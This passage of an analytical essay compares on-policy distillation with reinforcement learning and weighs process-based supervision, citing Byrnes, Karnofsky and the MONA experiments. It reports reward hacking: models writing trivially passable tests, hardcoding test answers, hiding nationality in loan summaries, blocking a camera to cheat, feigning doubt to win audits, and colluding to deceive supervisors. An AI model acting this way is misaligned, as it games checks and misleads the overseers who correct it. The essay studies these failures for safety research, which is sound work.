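On-policy distillation is thus a form of process supervision as well as imitation. Like PRIME, it scores each token using a ratio of two models' probabilities. Thinking Machines Lab also trains each token on its own score and ignores the scores of later tokens, as Farquhar and colleagues do with approval scores.

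### Comparisons at equal cost

The 2025 "Qwen3 Technical Report", on a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba, contains the best-known comparison of imitation with reinforcement learning. Alibaba's researchers started with an 8-billion-parameter model that had already been trained to imitate a teacher's examples, then compared two ways of training it further.

| Training | AIME 2024 | Graduate-level science questions | GPU-hours |
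|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of the teacher's examples | 55.0% | 55.6% | not reported |
| Then reinforcement learning | 67.6% | 61.3% | 17,920 |
| Or then on-policy distillation | 74.4% | 63.3% | 1,800 |

On-policy distillation gave better results with a tenth of the computation. Thinking Machines Lab repeated the experiment with its own student model, whose AIME score rose from 60% to 70% in about 150 training steps. The company estimates that ordinary imitation would have needed 9 to 30 times as much computation, depending on how much of the teacher's computation is counted.

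In a more direct test, the researchers improved a base model with reinforcement learning, then used it to teach a fresh copy of the same base model. The copy reached the teacher's AIME score in fewer than 10 steps, whereas reinforcement learning had taken 70. Because the copy could also learn from shorter solutions and smaller batches, it needed 50 to 100 times less compute overall. In a further test, the copy came close to its teacher's performance after practising on a single problem.

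These savings look much less general in a more careful study. *Unpacking the Compute Efficiency of Strong-to-Weak OPD against GRPO* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares on-policy distillation with GRPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm from *DeepSeekMath*, counting all the arithmetic that each method used in training. For a student with N_S parameters and a teacher with N_T, GRPO uses 10 N_S operations per token and distillation uses 10 N_S + 2 N_T. With a 4-billion-parameter student and a 32-billion-parameter teacher, distillation uses 2.6 times as many operations per token.

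When the teacher was a separate, stronger model, reinforcement learning generally did better than distillation. On one set of programming problems, it reached 46.4% with less than a fiftieth of the computation that distillation needed to peak at 36.7%. Reinforcement learning stayed ahead under nine variations in the set-up, including changes to the student's size and the learning rate. Only one change put distillation ahead, which was having the student write one solution per problem instead of eight, and it did so only when the training was all mathematics.

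Liu and colleagues even tried problems that seemed to favour distillation, because the student had failed each one 32 times in a row while the teacher solved them more than 60% of the time. Outcome rewards should have provided little signal, yet reinforcement learning still reached a higher score than distillation on problems of that kind, with less computation. A signal at every token is therefore not enough to make training efficient. The result also weakens the argument against reinforcement learning based on counting bits.

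The result was the opposite when the teacher was a copy of the student that had already been trained with reinforcement learning. The student then matched the teacher with a fiftieth of the computation the teacher's training had taken, which agrees with the finding from Thinking Machines Lab.

The difference seems to depend on how much the two models already have in common. Liu and colleagues compared the 16 tokens to which each model gave the highest probability at each point, and found that students came closer to their teachers when the two lists overlapped more at the start. With unfamiliar teachers, students' answers also grew until they hit the length limit. Having more in common at the start may partly explain Qwen3's good result, since its student had already imitated a teacher's examples. But such preparation did not rescue distillation in Liu and colleagues' own tests, so other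 differences must matter too.

### The teacher's own training

The obvious objection to counting distillation as a rival to outcome rewards is that the teacher was trained with outcome rewards. In the comparisons where distillation was most efficient, the reinforcement learning had already been done. Liu and colleagues accept this, and point out that for a single subject, distillation only adds computation, because the teacher is already the model the developer wanted.

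Thinking Machines Lab suggests that copying takes so much less computation because the student doesn't have to search. Reinforcement learning uses most of its computation to try one small change of strategy after another until something works. A student can skip the failed attempts and learn only the final strategy, just as a scientist can teach in an hour a result that took years to find. The company cites Sutton's essay, which pairs search with learning, in its explanation.

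The objection is right about the most capable models, which have no stronger model to copy and so must gain new abilities another way. But it does not show that outcome-only training is the best way to build a model, because a developer can use outcome rewards to search with one model and then train others to imitate the results.

Liu and colleagues measured how much computation this can save. They used reinforcement learning to train one specialist in mathematics and another in programming, both from the same base model, and then distilled both into a fresh copy of that model. The distillation took only 5.2% as much computation as training the specialists. The resulting model matched one trained by reinforcement learning on both subjects at once, and it took 42% less computation, including the specialists' training. With four subjects, the saving was about 32%. These models had only 4 billion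 parameters, so the percentages may not hold for the largest models.

The objection has more force when applied to the argument about catastrophic risk. If a teacher has learned from outcome rewards to edit test files, it will give such edits a high probability, and a student trained to imitate it will learn to make them without being rewarded for passing the tests. As with approval in advance, the score for each token doesn't depend on what happens afterwards, but here the score comes from a model that was itself trained on outcomes. We therefore can't assume that distillation removes whatever goals the teacher acquired.

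Thinking Machines Lab calls the teacher's score "unhackable", meaning that a student can get a low divergence only by doing what the teacher considers probable. But this doesn't guarantee that a student whose score is rising is getting better at the task. In *Scaling properties of same-family on-policy distillation*, Bao, Li and colleagues (2026) tracked students' accuracy in mathematics alongside the teacher's scores. Whenever accuracy started to fall late in training, the scores kept rising.

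### Whether an imitator can surpass its source

*Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) shows that a model trained to imitate a group of experts can sometimes outperform all of them. If the model learns to reproduce the group's average behaviour perfectly, and then acts with exactly those probabilities, it can't beat the best expert. But it sometimes can if a developer lowers its temperature, which makes it favour its most probable choices more strongly.

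Suppose that in some chess position each player finds the best move 40% of the time and picks each of three bad moves 20% of the time. A model that imitates them perfectly also finds the best move 40% of the time. Sampling at temperature τ usually means raising each probability to the power 1/τ and rescaling the results to add up to 1. The model then finds the best move 57% of the time at a temperature of 0.5, 84% of the time at 0.25, and almost always near zero. Sampling near zero amounts to a majority vote among the players, which cancels out mistakes they do not share. If half of them fell for the same blunder, the model would make that blunder almost every time at a temperature near zero.

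Zhang and colleagues tested this with records of human games from the chess website Lichess. They trained a small model, with 50 million parameters, to predict the text of the games, without giving it the board or the rules. They trained one version only on games by players rated up to 1000, and another only on games by those rated up to 1300. At a temperature close to zero, both played at a rating of about 1500. Most of the improvement came from a small share of positions, probably the ones in which a weak player would have made a serious mistake.

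A third version, trained on players rated up to 1500, did not surpass them. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to a lack of diversity in its data. Voting therefore gives an imitator a limited advantage, and a rating of 1500 is far below expert level. These results show no sign of the steady progress that AlphaGo Zero made by imitating its own search.

An imitator can also bring abilities of its own. Bao and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train teachers with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, then paired each with students in the same size range. Whenever the teacher was smaller than the student, the student's best score was higher than the teacher's. A large student starts with more knowledge, so this is not very surprising. More usefully, they found that a large student still improved at first, even with the weakest teacher.

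They summarise the best scores in a formula for the student's remaining error, the share of problems it still gets wrong:

error = 0.97 × S^−0.30 × T^0.27 × (teacher's error)^0.95

S and T are the sizes of the student and teacher in billions of parameters, with T capped at S. For a given teacher, doubling the student's size removes about 19% of the student's remaining error. Halving the teacher's error while keeping its size fixed removes about 48%. Because the exponent on T is positive, the smaller of two teachers with equal scores is better.

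Bao and colleagues tried chains in which a small model teaches a slightly larger one, which then teaches the next. Every chain ended below what the largest student achieved by learning directly from the smallest teacher, although one might expect from the formula that the error would keep shrinking. When teacher and student were the same size, the student finished within half a percentage point of what reinforcement learning would have given it. Liu and colleagues, however, often saw students overtake teachers that were copies of the students trained with reinforcement learning. One student scored 35.8% after learning from a teacher that scored 33.9%. In the most striking case, a student scored 51% and its teacher 40%, a gap they could not explain.

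So the claim is false as a strict rule, because imitators can remove their sources' scattered errors and combine what they copy with what they already know. But these experiments give no evidence that imitators can keep improving indefinitely without a new source of information.

### Imitating a model's own successes

One such source is a check on the result. In 2022, Zelikman and colleagues at Stanford and Google described STaR, a method that trains a model on its own reasoning. The model writes reasoning and an answer for each problem, a program discards the attempts with wrong answers, and the model learns to imitate the rest. If it fails a problem, it gets the correct answer as a hint and tries to write reasoning that leads there. The process then repeats with the improved model. On a test of common-sense questions, a 6-billion-parameter model reached 72.5% this way, compared with 60.0%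 when it learned only to predict the answers.

Every example here comes from the model, and the objective is ordinary imitation. But all the new information comes from the filter, which is an outcome signal. Suppose the model solves a problem with probability *p*, and R is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. The average push from imitating the successful attempts is:

E[ R × ∇ log π(y) ] / p = ∇p / p = ∇ log p

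The first update from imitating successes therefore points in the same direction as reinforcement learning on the outcome, along ∇p. The two methods diverge later, when the model keeps training on attempts written by an earlier version of itself. Imitation also never directly lowers the probability of a failed attempt, and the filter for successes, like any outcome reward, accepts right answers reached by bad reasoning.

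DeepSeek used such a filter to prepare R1's teaching material. About 600,000 of the 800,000 examples were reasoning samples that passed a check after an earlier version of the model wrote them. The student models that imitated them never received an outcome reward, but outcomes had shaped both the training of the model that wrote the examples and the selection of the examples.

### The mixture in open-weight models

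Technical reports on several leading open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, describe a mixture of all these signals. DeepSeek's V4 is a well-documented case.

| Stage of training | Main signal |
|---|---|
| Pretraining on 32 to 33 trillion tokens, including records of agents at work | text prediction |
| Fine-tuning of separate specialists | imitation of examples |
| Reinforcement learning for specialists on tasks that are easy to check | outcome rewards from rules and test cases |
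| Reinforcement learning for specialists on tasks that are hard to check | a model's judgement, guided by written rubrics |
| Merging of more than ten specialists into one model | on-policy distillation |

DeepSeek used to finish training with reinforcement learning on a mixture of subjects. This often made the model worse at some of them, so for V4 DeepSeek "entirely replaced" that stage with on-policy distillation. The student model learns to match the teacher model's probabilities for every token in the vocabulary, rather than only for the token the student wrote. This makes training more stable.

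For tasks that are hard to check, DeepSeek now uses the model being trained as the judge, and reinforcement learning improves its judging along with its answers. This replaces a separate reward model trained on large numbers of human ratings. DeepSeek reports that the new method needs only a small, varied set of human annotations.

Other developers use similar recipes. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2026) lists Qwen3, MiMo and GLM-5 among the models trained with on-policy distillation, and Liu and colleagues add Kimi K3 and Nemotron-Cascade 2. They also note that the reports on V4, Kimi K3 and Nemotron-Cascade 2 present merging specialists as an engineering choice and do not compare it with alternatives using the same amount of compute.

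These recipes are evidence against the idea that competition will drive developers to use outcome rewards alone. Competing companies have chosen to begin and end training with imitation, though they also use outcome rewards, which give the specialists much of the skill that is then imitated.

### Limits on text prediction

The division of labour between the two has become a policy question. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers agree on common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not cross them until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. He wants perplexity to serve as a shared measure for comparing developers and informing safety standards, as quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

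Kaplan welcomes the idea of a limit on pretraining loss but objects that this loss does not depend on reinforcement learning at all. 凤凰网's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026) reports his figures for OpenAI's models. GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, but on a combined capability score GPT-4o got 127 and o1 got 142.5. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 first, although it was the weaker model.

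Kaplan also thinks developers could make their loss look worse without making their models weaker. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) make a similar point and note that Pachocki himself lists progress outside pretraining as a difficulty. They still think a limit would be good, though not as good as other ways of slowing AI down.

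Kaplan's third objection is the most relevant to the argument about risk. If developers are not allowed to improve text prediction, they will put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to produce models that depart from human intentions. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments, and Kaplan says there is evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents.

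His comparison of o1 with GPT-4o is good evidence that reinforcement learning can add a great deal to a model without better text prediction. His prediction about developers' behaviour is more speculative, since it depends on how much further reinforcement learning can improve a fixed base model. Khatri and colleagues found that a larger model had a much higher performance ceiling, so a limit on pretraining might eventually hold back reinforcement learning too. Until then, the limit would encourage the kind of training that worries Kaplan most.

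## Can a system judged on its steps discover what its supervisor does not know?

A system judged on its steps can discover new facts, because a supervisor can approve an experiment without knowing how it will turn out. New methods are harder to discover, because the supervisor can reward only steps that look promising in advance. For anyone who wants agents to make their own discoveries, as Sutton does, this limit is the strongest argument against supervising steps.

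The loss can add up over a long plan. If a supervisor recognises the best option at 95% of steps, a 40-step plan has only a 13% chance (0.95⁴⁰) of keeping the best option at every step. The system loses little if the supervisor usually approves a step that is nearly as good, but it may lose most of the benefit if the best steps work only in combination.

### Byrnes's case that approval is expensive

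Steven Byrnes (2023), in *Thoughts on "Process-Based Supervision"*, argues that approval could make an advanced AI system nearly useless. He analyses a proposal that Holden Karnofsky (2022) discussed in *How might we align transformative AI if it's developed very soon?* and later explained to him. The system thinks for a while, cut off from the internet and people, and then proposes one step, such as sending an email. An auditor scores a small share of these steps before anyone carries them out. Each score is used to train only the thinking since the previous step.

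If the training works as intended, the system optimises only for how its next proposal would look in an audit, so any progress on the project has to come from the auditor's scores. Byrnes points out that no human employee works like this. Even a lazy employee who sends an email knows that someone may read it and reply.

He doubts that the auditor will have enough context to score proposals well. Suppose the system is designing an aircraft and proposes to email the bolt supplier to ask at what temperature the factory tempers its steel. This may be exactly the right question, but the auditor can tell only by understanding the design so far and a good deal of aerospace engineering and metallurgy. The system chooses by score alone, so the auditor must not only find the email reasonable but also score it above a thousand or a million similar proposals that would not help.

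This is demanding, as a rough example shows. Suppose only one of 1,000 possible emails is useful, and the auditor always approves it but also approves 1% of the others. About ten useless emails then score as well as the useful one, so a system that picks at random among the approved emails finds the useful one about 10% of the time. If only one in a million is useful, the chance falls to 0.01%.

The auditor's job is much easier if the system starts from human examples. A model trained on a lot of engineers' correspondence might give the useful email a probability of 20% before any audit. If audits then eliminate 99% of the useless alternatives, that probability rises to 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.01) = 96%. Byrnes warns that his argument may not apply to language models, because he assumes that advanced AI will learn mainly by reinforcement learning, with a learned model of the world.

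Byrnes also expects trouble with steps meant to find something out. In his example, a system working on laser sensors for cars says it is unsure how to calculate the legal limit for certain laser pulses, and asks to buy the official safety standard for $225. The auditor can't tell whether the system is really unsure, since it may already know the answer and be feigning doubt to earn a good score. The auditor therefore can't reliably limit rewards to purchases that help resolve the system's doubts, and may also reward ones that only look useful.

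His last objection is that an auditor would reject good steps whose reasons nobody can follow. The standard example is move 37 in the second game between AlphaGo and the Go champion Lee Sedol. Top players first thought it was a blunder and only understood how good it was after the game. Byrnes quotes expert players who said that if they had played like AlphaGo, "our teachers would slap our wrists". An auditor with the same training would have given the move a low score. AlphaGo could learn to value such moves because part of its training rewarded it for winning.

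Byrnes concludes that the cost of approval for future systems is "potentially infinite", meaning that they might be unable to do anything significant. For the systems of 2023, which were not very good at working things out or learning from their mistakes, he thought the cost might be zero or even negative. He also worries that his objections have good answers he hasn't found.

### Karnofsky's more hopeful view

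Karnofsky thinks training on approval removes the more likely source of danger, which is rewarding a system for pursuing unintended outcomes. In a remark that Byrnes quotes, he accepts that a system trained on approval could still acquire goals its developers did not intend, but he considers this "noticeably less likely" to cause a problem.

Byrnes agrees that approval would stop developers from accidentally rewarding small, unnoticed grabs for money or influence. He still expects the system to develop preferences about the future, because an auditor's score depends partly on what the auditor expects to happen, and thinking about consequences will help the system predict that score. Those preferences could become dangerous in a situation unlike any in training. So their disagreement about safety is mostly about how much of the problem remains once developers stop rewarding results.

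Byrnes also thinks the drawbacks are much greater than Karnofsky does. In his 2022 post, Karnofsky imagines a company that is about to build extremely capable AI and has to keep its supervision from falling behind. He suggests having AI systems check each other. A checker only has to spot the opportunities for deception that the other system would spot, so it doesn't need to be better than people at everything. Spotting them is easier if the two systems work in similar ways. The supervision effort would then grow along with the systems' abilities.

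This approach addresses the worry that human supervision can't scale, but Karnofsky sees two ways it could fail. People may be unable to tell which of two disagreeing systems is right, or the systems may cooperate to deceive them.

### The MONA experiments

Farquhar and colleagues turned the same idea into a training method and called it MONA, for "myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval". Ordinary reinforcement learning adds the rewards expected from later steps to an action's own reward, *r*ₜ. MONA instead adds *A*ₜ, a supervisor's advance forecast of how much the action will help:

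maximise rₜ + Aₜ

Farquhar and colleagues prove that training then gives the system no incentive to influence later states or rewards. The system still has an incentive to make the present step look better than it is.

MONA was tested in three environments, two of which used a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash. In those two, MONA and ordinary reinforcement learning used the same rewards and differed only in whether an early step got credit for rewards earned by later steps.

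| Task | Ordinary reinforcement learning | MONA |
|---|---|---|
| Write tests for a programming problem, then code that passes them | very easy tests; high reward, but poor results on separate tests | better tests; lower reward, but better results on separate tests |
| Summarise a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decide from the summary | nationality hidden in the summary; nearly perfect decisions | nationality not used; about 70% correct |
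| Push one box into a hole while a camera watches | camera blocked, two boxes pushed in | one box pushed in |

In the programming task, the reward for tests depended on whether they were valid and correct, but not on how thorough they were. Ordinary reinforcement learning taught the model to exploit this by writing tests that trivial code could pass. MONA did not teach this, because easier tests earned no extra reward at the step where the model wrote them.

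In the loan task, nationality predicted the right decision every time and the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70% of the time, so a score well above 70% showed that the model was using nationality. In one example, a Welsh teacher and an otherwise identical English teacher each earned $355 a year more than they spent. The ordinarily trained model's summaries said the Welsh teacher had very little debt for her income but warned about the English teacher's tiny margin. When the researchers changed only the nationality on applications, this model's accuracy fell sharply, while the MONA model's did not.

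The camera task is a small grid in which each box pushed into the hole earns 1 point and each move subtracts 0.01. The episode ends when the camera sees a box go in. If the honest route of pushing in one box takes 6 moves, it earns 1 − 0.06 = 0.94. If blocking the camera and pushing in both boxes takes 20 moves, it earns 2 − 0.20 = 1.80, so ordinary reinforcement learning favours blocking the camera. In MONA, the supervisor's forecast assumed that the agent would finish honestly. Moving a box in front of the camera doesn't bring that finish closer, so it earns no approval.

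MONA therefore lost reward in all three tasks, but only reward that the designers did not want it to get. Farquhar and colleagues had chosen tasks in which cheating earned the highest score. Byrnes's objection is about tasks where the result measures success well but the supervisor fails to recognise a good step, and the experiments did not include any. Farquhar and colleagues accept that move 37 would be "difficult, if not impossible" to reach with MONA.

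The experiments do show that a system can surpass a supervisor no more capable than itself. In the loan task, the model being trained and the model scoring its summaries started out the same, yet the trained model's decisions improved. Judging a proposal is often easier than thinking of one, so a supervisor can pick out good ideas that it would not have had. In Farquhar and colleagues' online discussion of the paper, one of the team added that some of the feedback, such as whether a loan decision was correct, did not come from a model. The improvement was therefore not due to the supervisor's judgement alone.

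MONA also does nothing to prevent cheating within a single step. In the programming task, the model sometimes wrote code that recognised each test and returned the expected answer. Shorter steps leave less room for this but give the supervisor more steps to judge.

### A learned supervisor in 2026

The camera experiment used a perfect forecast, which no real supervisor could provide. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) replaced it with a learned forecast. Two simple classifiers estimated the probabilities that an action belonged to intended behaviour and to cheating, and the reward was the difference between them.

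| Training | Cheated | Did the task as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA, perfect forecast | 0% | 99.9% |
| MONA, best learned forecast | 0% | 11.9% |

The first two rows come from data that the MONA team had released, and only the last is a new training run. In that run, the learned supervisor prevented cheating but also most of the useful behaviour. However, the run lasted only 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments, so the system may not have learned either to cheat or to do the task well. Heath is similarly cautious, and we can infer little from the result about whether a better supervisor or longer training would recover the useful behaviour.

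### How far AI assistance can go

A supervisor can use more computation to check each step. In the bolt example, an auditor who wrongly approves 1% of useless emails would approve about 10,000 out of a million, so the system would almost never pick the useful one. If each email had to pass three independent checks with the same error rate, only about one useless email in a million would get through, and the system would pick the useful one about 63% of the time. But if all the checkers lack the same piece of context, they will make the same mistakes, and adding more checkers won't help.

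One reader of Farquhar and colleagues' summary suggested a debate in which two copies of the model argue until a human is convinced which of two possible next steps is better. A judge model learns to imitate the human's decisions, and its scores train the system. The human would prefer several smaller steps that each make sense to a leap that nobody can follow, even a correct one. This could recover some of what Byrnes thinks approval would lose, because training would reward the system for learning to explain a surprising method it had found.

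Move 37 shows the limit of this approach. A supervisor with a strong Go program could have used it to evaluate the move, and might well have approved the move. But the strongest Go programs learned to judge positions from the results of millions of games, so the discovery would still have come from outcome training, and the supervisor would only have passed it on.

Relying on a better forecast can also bring back the cheating that approval is meant to prevent. Farquhar and colleagues describe a supervisor in the loan task who consults a prediction market, where traders bet on results. The traders might notice the nationality hidden in a summary and correctly predict a high score. The supervisor would then approve the summary without knowing why it would work. Farquhar and colleagues therefore rank ways of producing approval by how much they depend on results. The safest and most restrictive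 is for supervisors to ask whether a step would help them finish the task themselves. Playing out the whole task and scoring the result is the least safe, since it amounts to ordinary reinforcement learning.

AI assistance helps most when the supervisor could follow the reasons for a step but lacks the time or background, and less when the only evidence for a step is that similar steps have worked before.

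### A research project that takes two years to judge

Ought responds differently to the argument for outcomes, arguing that many important tasks don't provide any to train on. Collecting results is expensive or impossible for forecasts over decades, government policy and much research, yet people still do such work. Ought gives the example of the James Webb Space Telescope, which engineers expected to work because they understood its parts and the plan for unfolding it, not because they had launched many similar telescopes and kept the design that worked.

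Suppose an AI system has to develop a paint that keeps barnacles off ships for two years, and the project takes 200 steps. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero for 10,400 rounds, using groups of 16 attempts. Each round with the paint would take two years, so a developer could complete only five in a decade. More chips would speed up the system's computation but wouldn't shorten the paint's time in the sea. Running more projects at once would give better information per round, but each project would need its own laboratory work and test panels.

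Supporters of outcome rewards can answer that the system doesn't have to be trained on the final result. A value function could learn to predict that result from the state of the paint after three months. Ivan Vendrov, commenting on Ought's essay, suggests that limited human supervision may be better spent on specifying the outcome well, which here could mean designing a good three-month test. Or the system could learn general research skills on short tasks and apply them to long ones, as Greenblatt expects. These are good answers, but they all need some source for a prediction about two-year results. Ought's reply therefore shows that outcome training can't simply be scaled up on such projects, but it doesn't show that approval would work better.

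Approval gives much faster feedback because a supervisor can score the system's first proposals the same day, although proposals that respond to the sea tests still have to wait for those tests. The harder question is whether the scores are any good, and AI assistance affects each of Byrnes's objections differently.

The supervisor's lack of context is mostly a problem of cost. Suppose the supervisor audits 10 of the 200 steps. If each audit means redoing the project up to that point, it takes half a project's work on average, and the 10 audits raise the total cost sixfold. If an AI assistant can instead read the project's records for 1% of the project's cost, the audits add only 10%. Even the sixfold cost could be overcome with time. If each dollar keeps buying about 49% more computation every year, as Epoch AI estimates it did from 2023 to 2025, then in about four and a half years an audited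 project would cost what an unaudited one costs today. But competitors who skip the audits would benefit from the same improvement, so they would stay ahead.

Steps that gather information are a harder case. For example, the system might plan to spend three months building a tank that wears paint out quickly, but the tank would reveal nothing about any paint until it was finished. Hassoon and Dredze (2026) prove in *Capability-Gated Planning* that a planner which scores actions by the information they yield within a fixed number of steps will never start building an instrument that takes longer than that to yield information, if it can run some weaker test instead.

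The proof uses a yes-or-no question and a weak test that takes 1 unit per run. Suppose the weak test is right 55% of the time, and a perfect instrument takes three steps of 10 units each to build. Reaching 95% confidence with the weak test takes about 136 units on average, while building the instrument and using it once takes 31. If the weak test is right only 50.5% of the time, it takes about 13,300 units on average, and the instrument still takes 31. A planner that looks only two steps ahead keeps running the weak test in both cases.

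The theorem applies to short-sighted scoring, not to all approval. A supervisor who foresees what the tank will make possible can approve it on the first day, and Hassoon and Dredze's own planner succeeds by giving credit for instruments in this way. An AI assistant could help the supervisor by mapping which experiments depend on which equipment. It would help less with the $225 laser standard, because nobody can tell what the system has already learned without a way to read its internal state.

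If the system proposes a strange pigment for reasons that nobody can follow, an assistant can search the literature, run simulations and question the system, but it can't find out how the pigment behaves in the sea without testing it there. Its forecasts of two-year results can improve only as fast as evidence about such results accumulates, however many chips it has. The supervisor can approve a cheap test panel without believing in the pigment, and two years later may learn something that neither the supervisor nor the system knew at the start. Small trials let a system pursue ideas its supervisor doubts, provided that the trials are safe and someone can pay for them even if most fail.

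### How to tell whether the cost grows with scale

The best test would be to train pairs of models at several sizes on tasks with reliable final results, rewarding one model in each pair for those results and the other for steps its supervisor approves in advance. The developers would hide the results from the supervisor and use the second model's results only to compare it with the first. Suppose small models trained on approval need three times as much computation as those trained on results to reach the same score. If large models need 30 times as much, Byrnes is right that the disadvantage grows. If the ratio falls towards one as models get larger, the assistance given to the supervisor is keeping up. The comparison also has to include the supervisor's computation and any cheating by the model trained on results.

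Go would be a good place to start, because results are easy to obtain and nobody disputes them. Researchers could record how often a supervisor with AI assistants rejects a move that later proves best, and see whether this becomes rarer as the supervisor gets more computation. The assistants would have to be trained without game results, because otherwise the supervisor's judgments would also depend on outcome training. For slow projects, researchers could give supervisors the records of old projects up to a certain date and ask them to rank the possible next steps. This works only if the assistants have had no access to information about how the projects ended.

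The evidence so far is thin. DeepSeek's proof verifier improved with more computation and took over work from experts, which suggests that the disadvantage of judging steps can shrink where a supervisor can check everything on the page. Tasks that depend on the outside world still need testing. A reader asked Farquhar and colleagues to compare MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning on tasks that had not been chosen because they offered opportunities to cheat. A team member replied that they also wanted to see this comparison. The team had tried more realistic settings at the start but found it very hard to get any multi-step reinforcement learning to work on language models, and its core members had since moved on to other projects.
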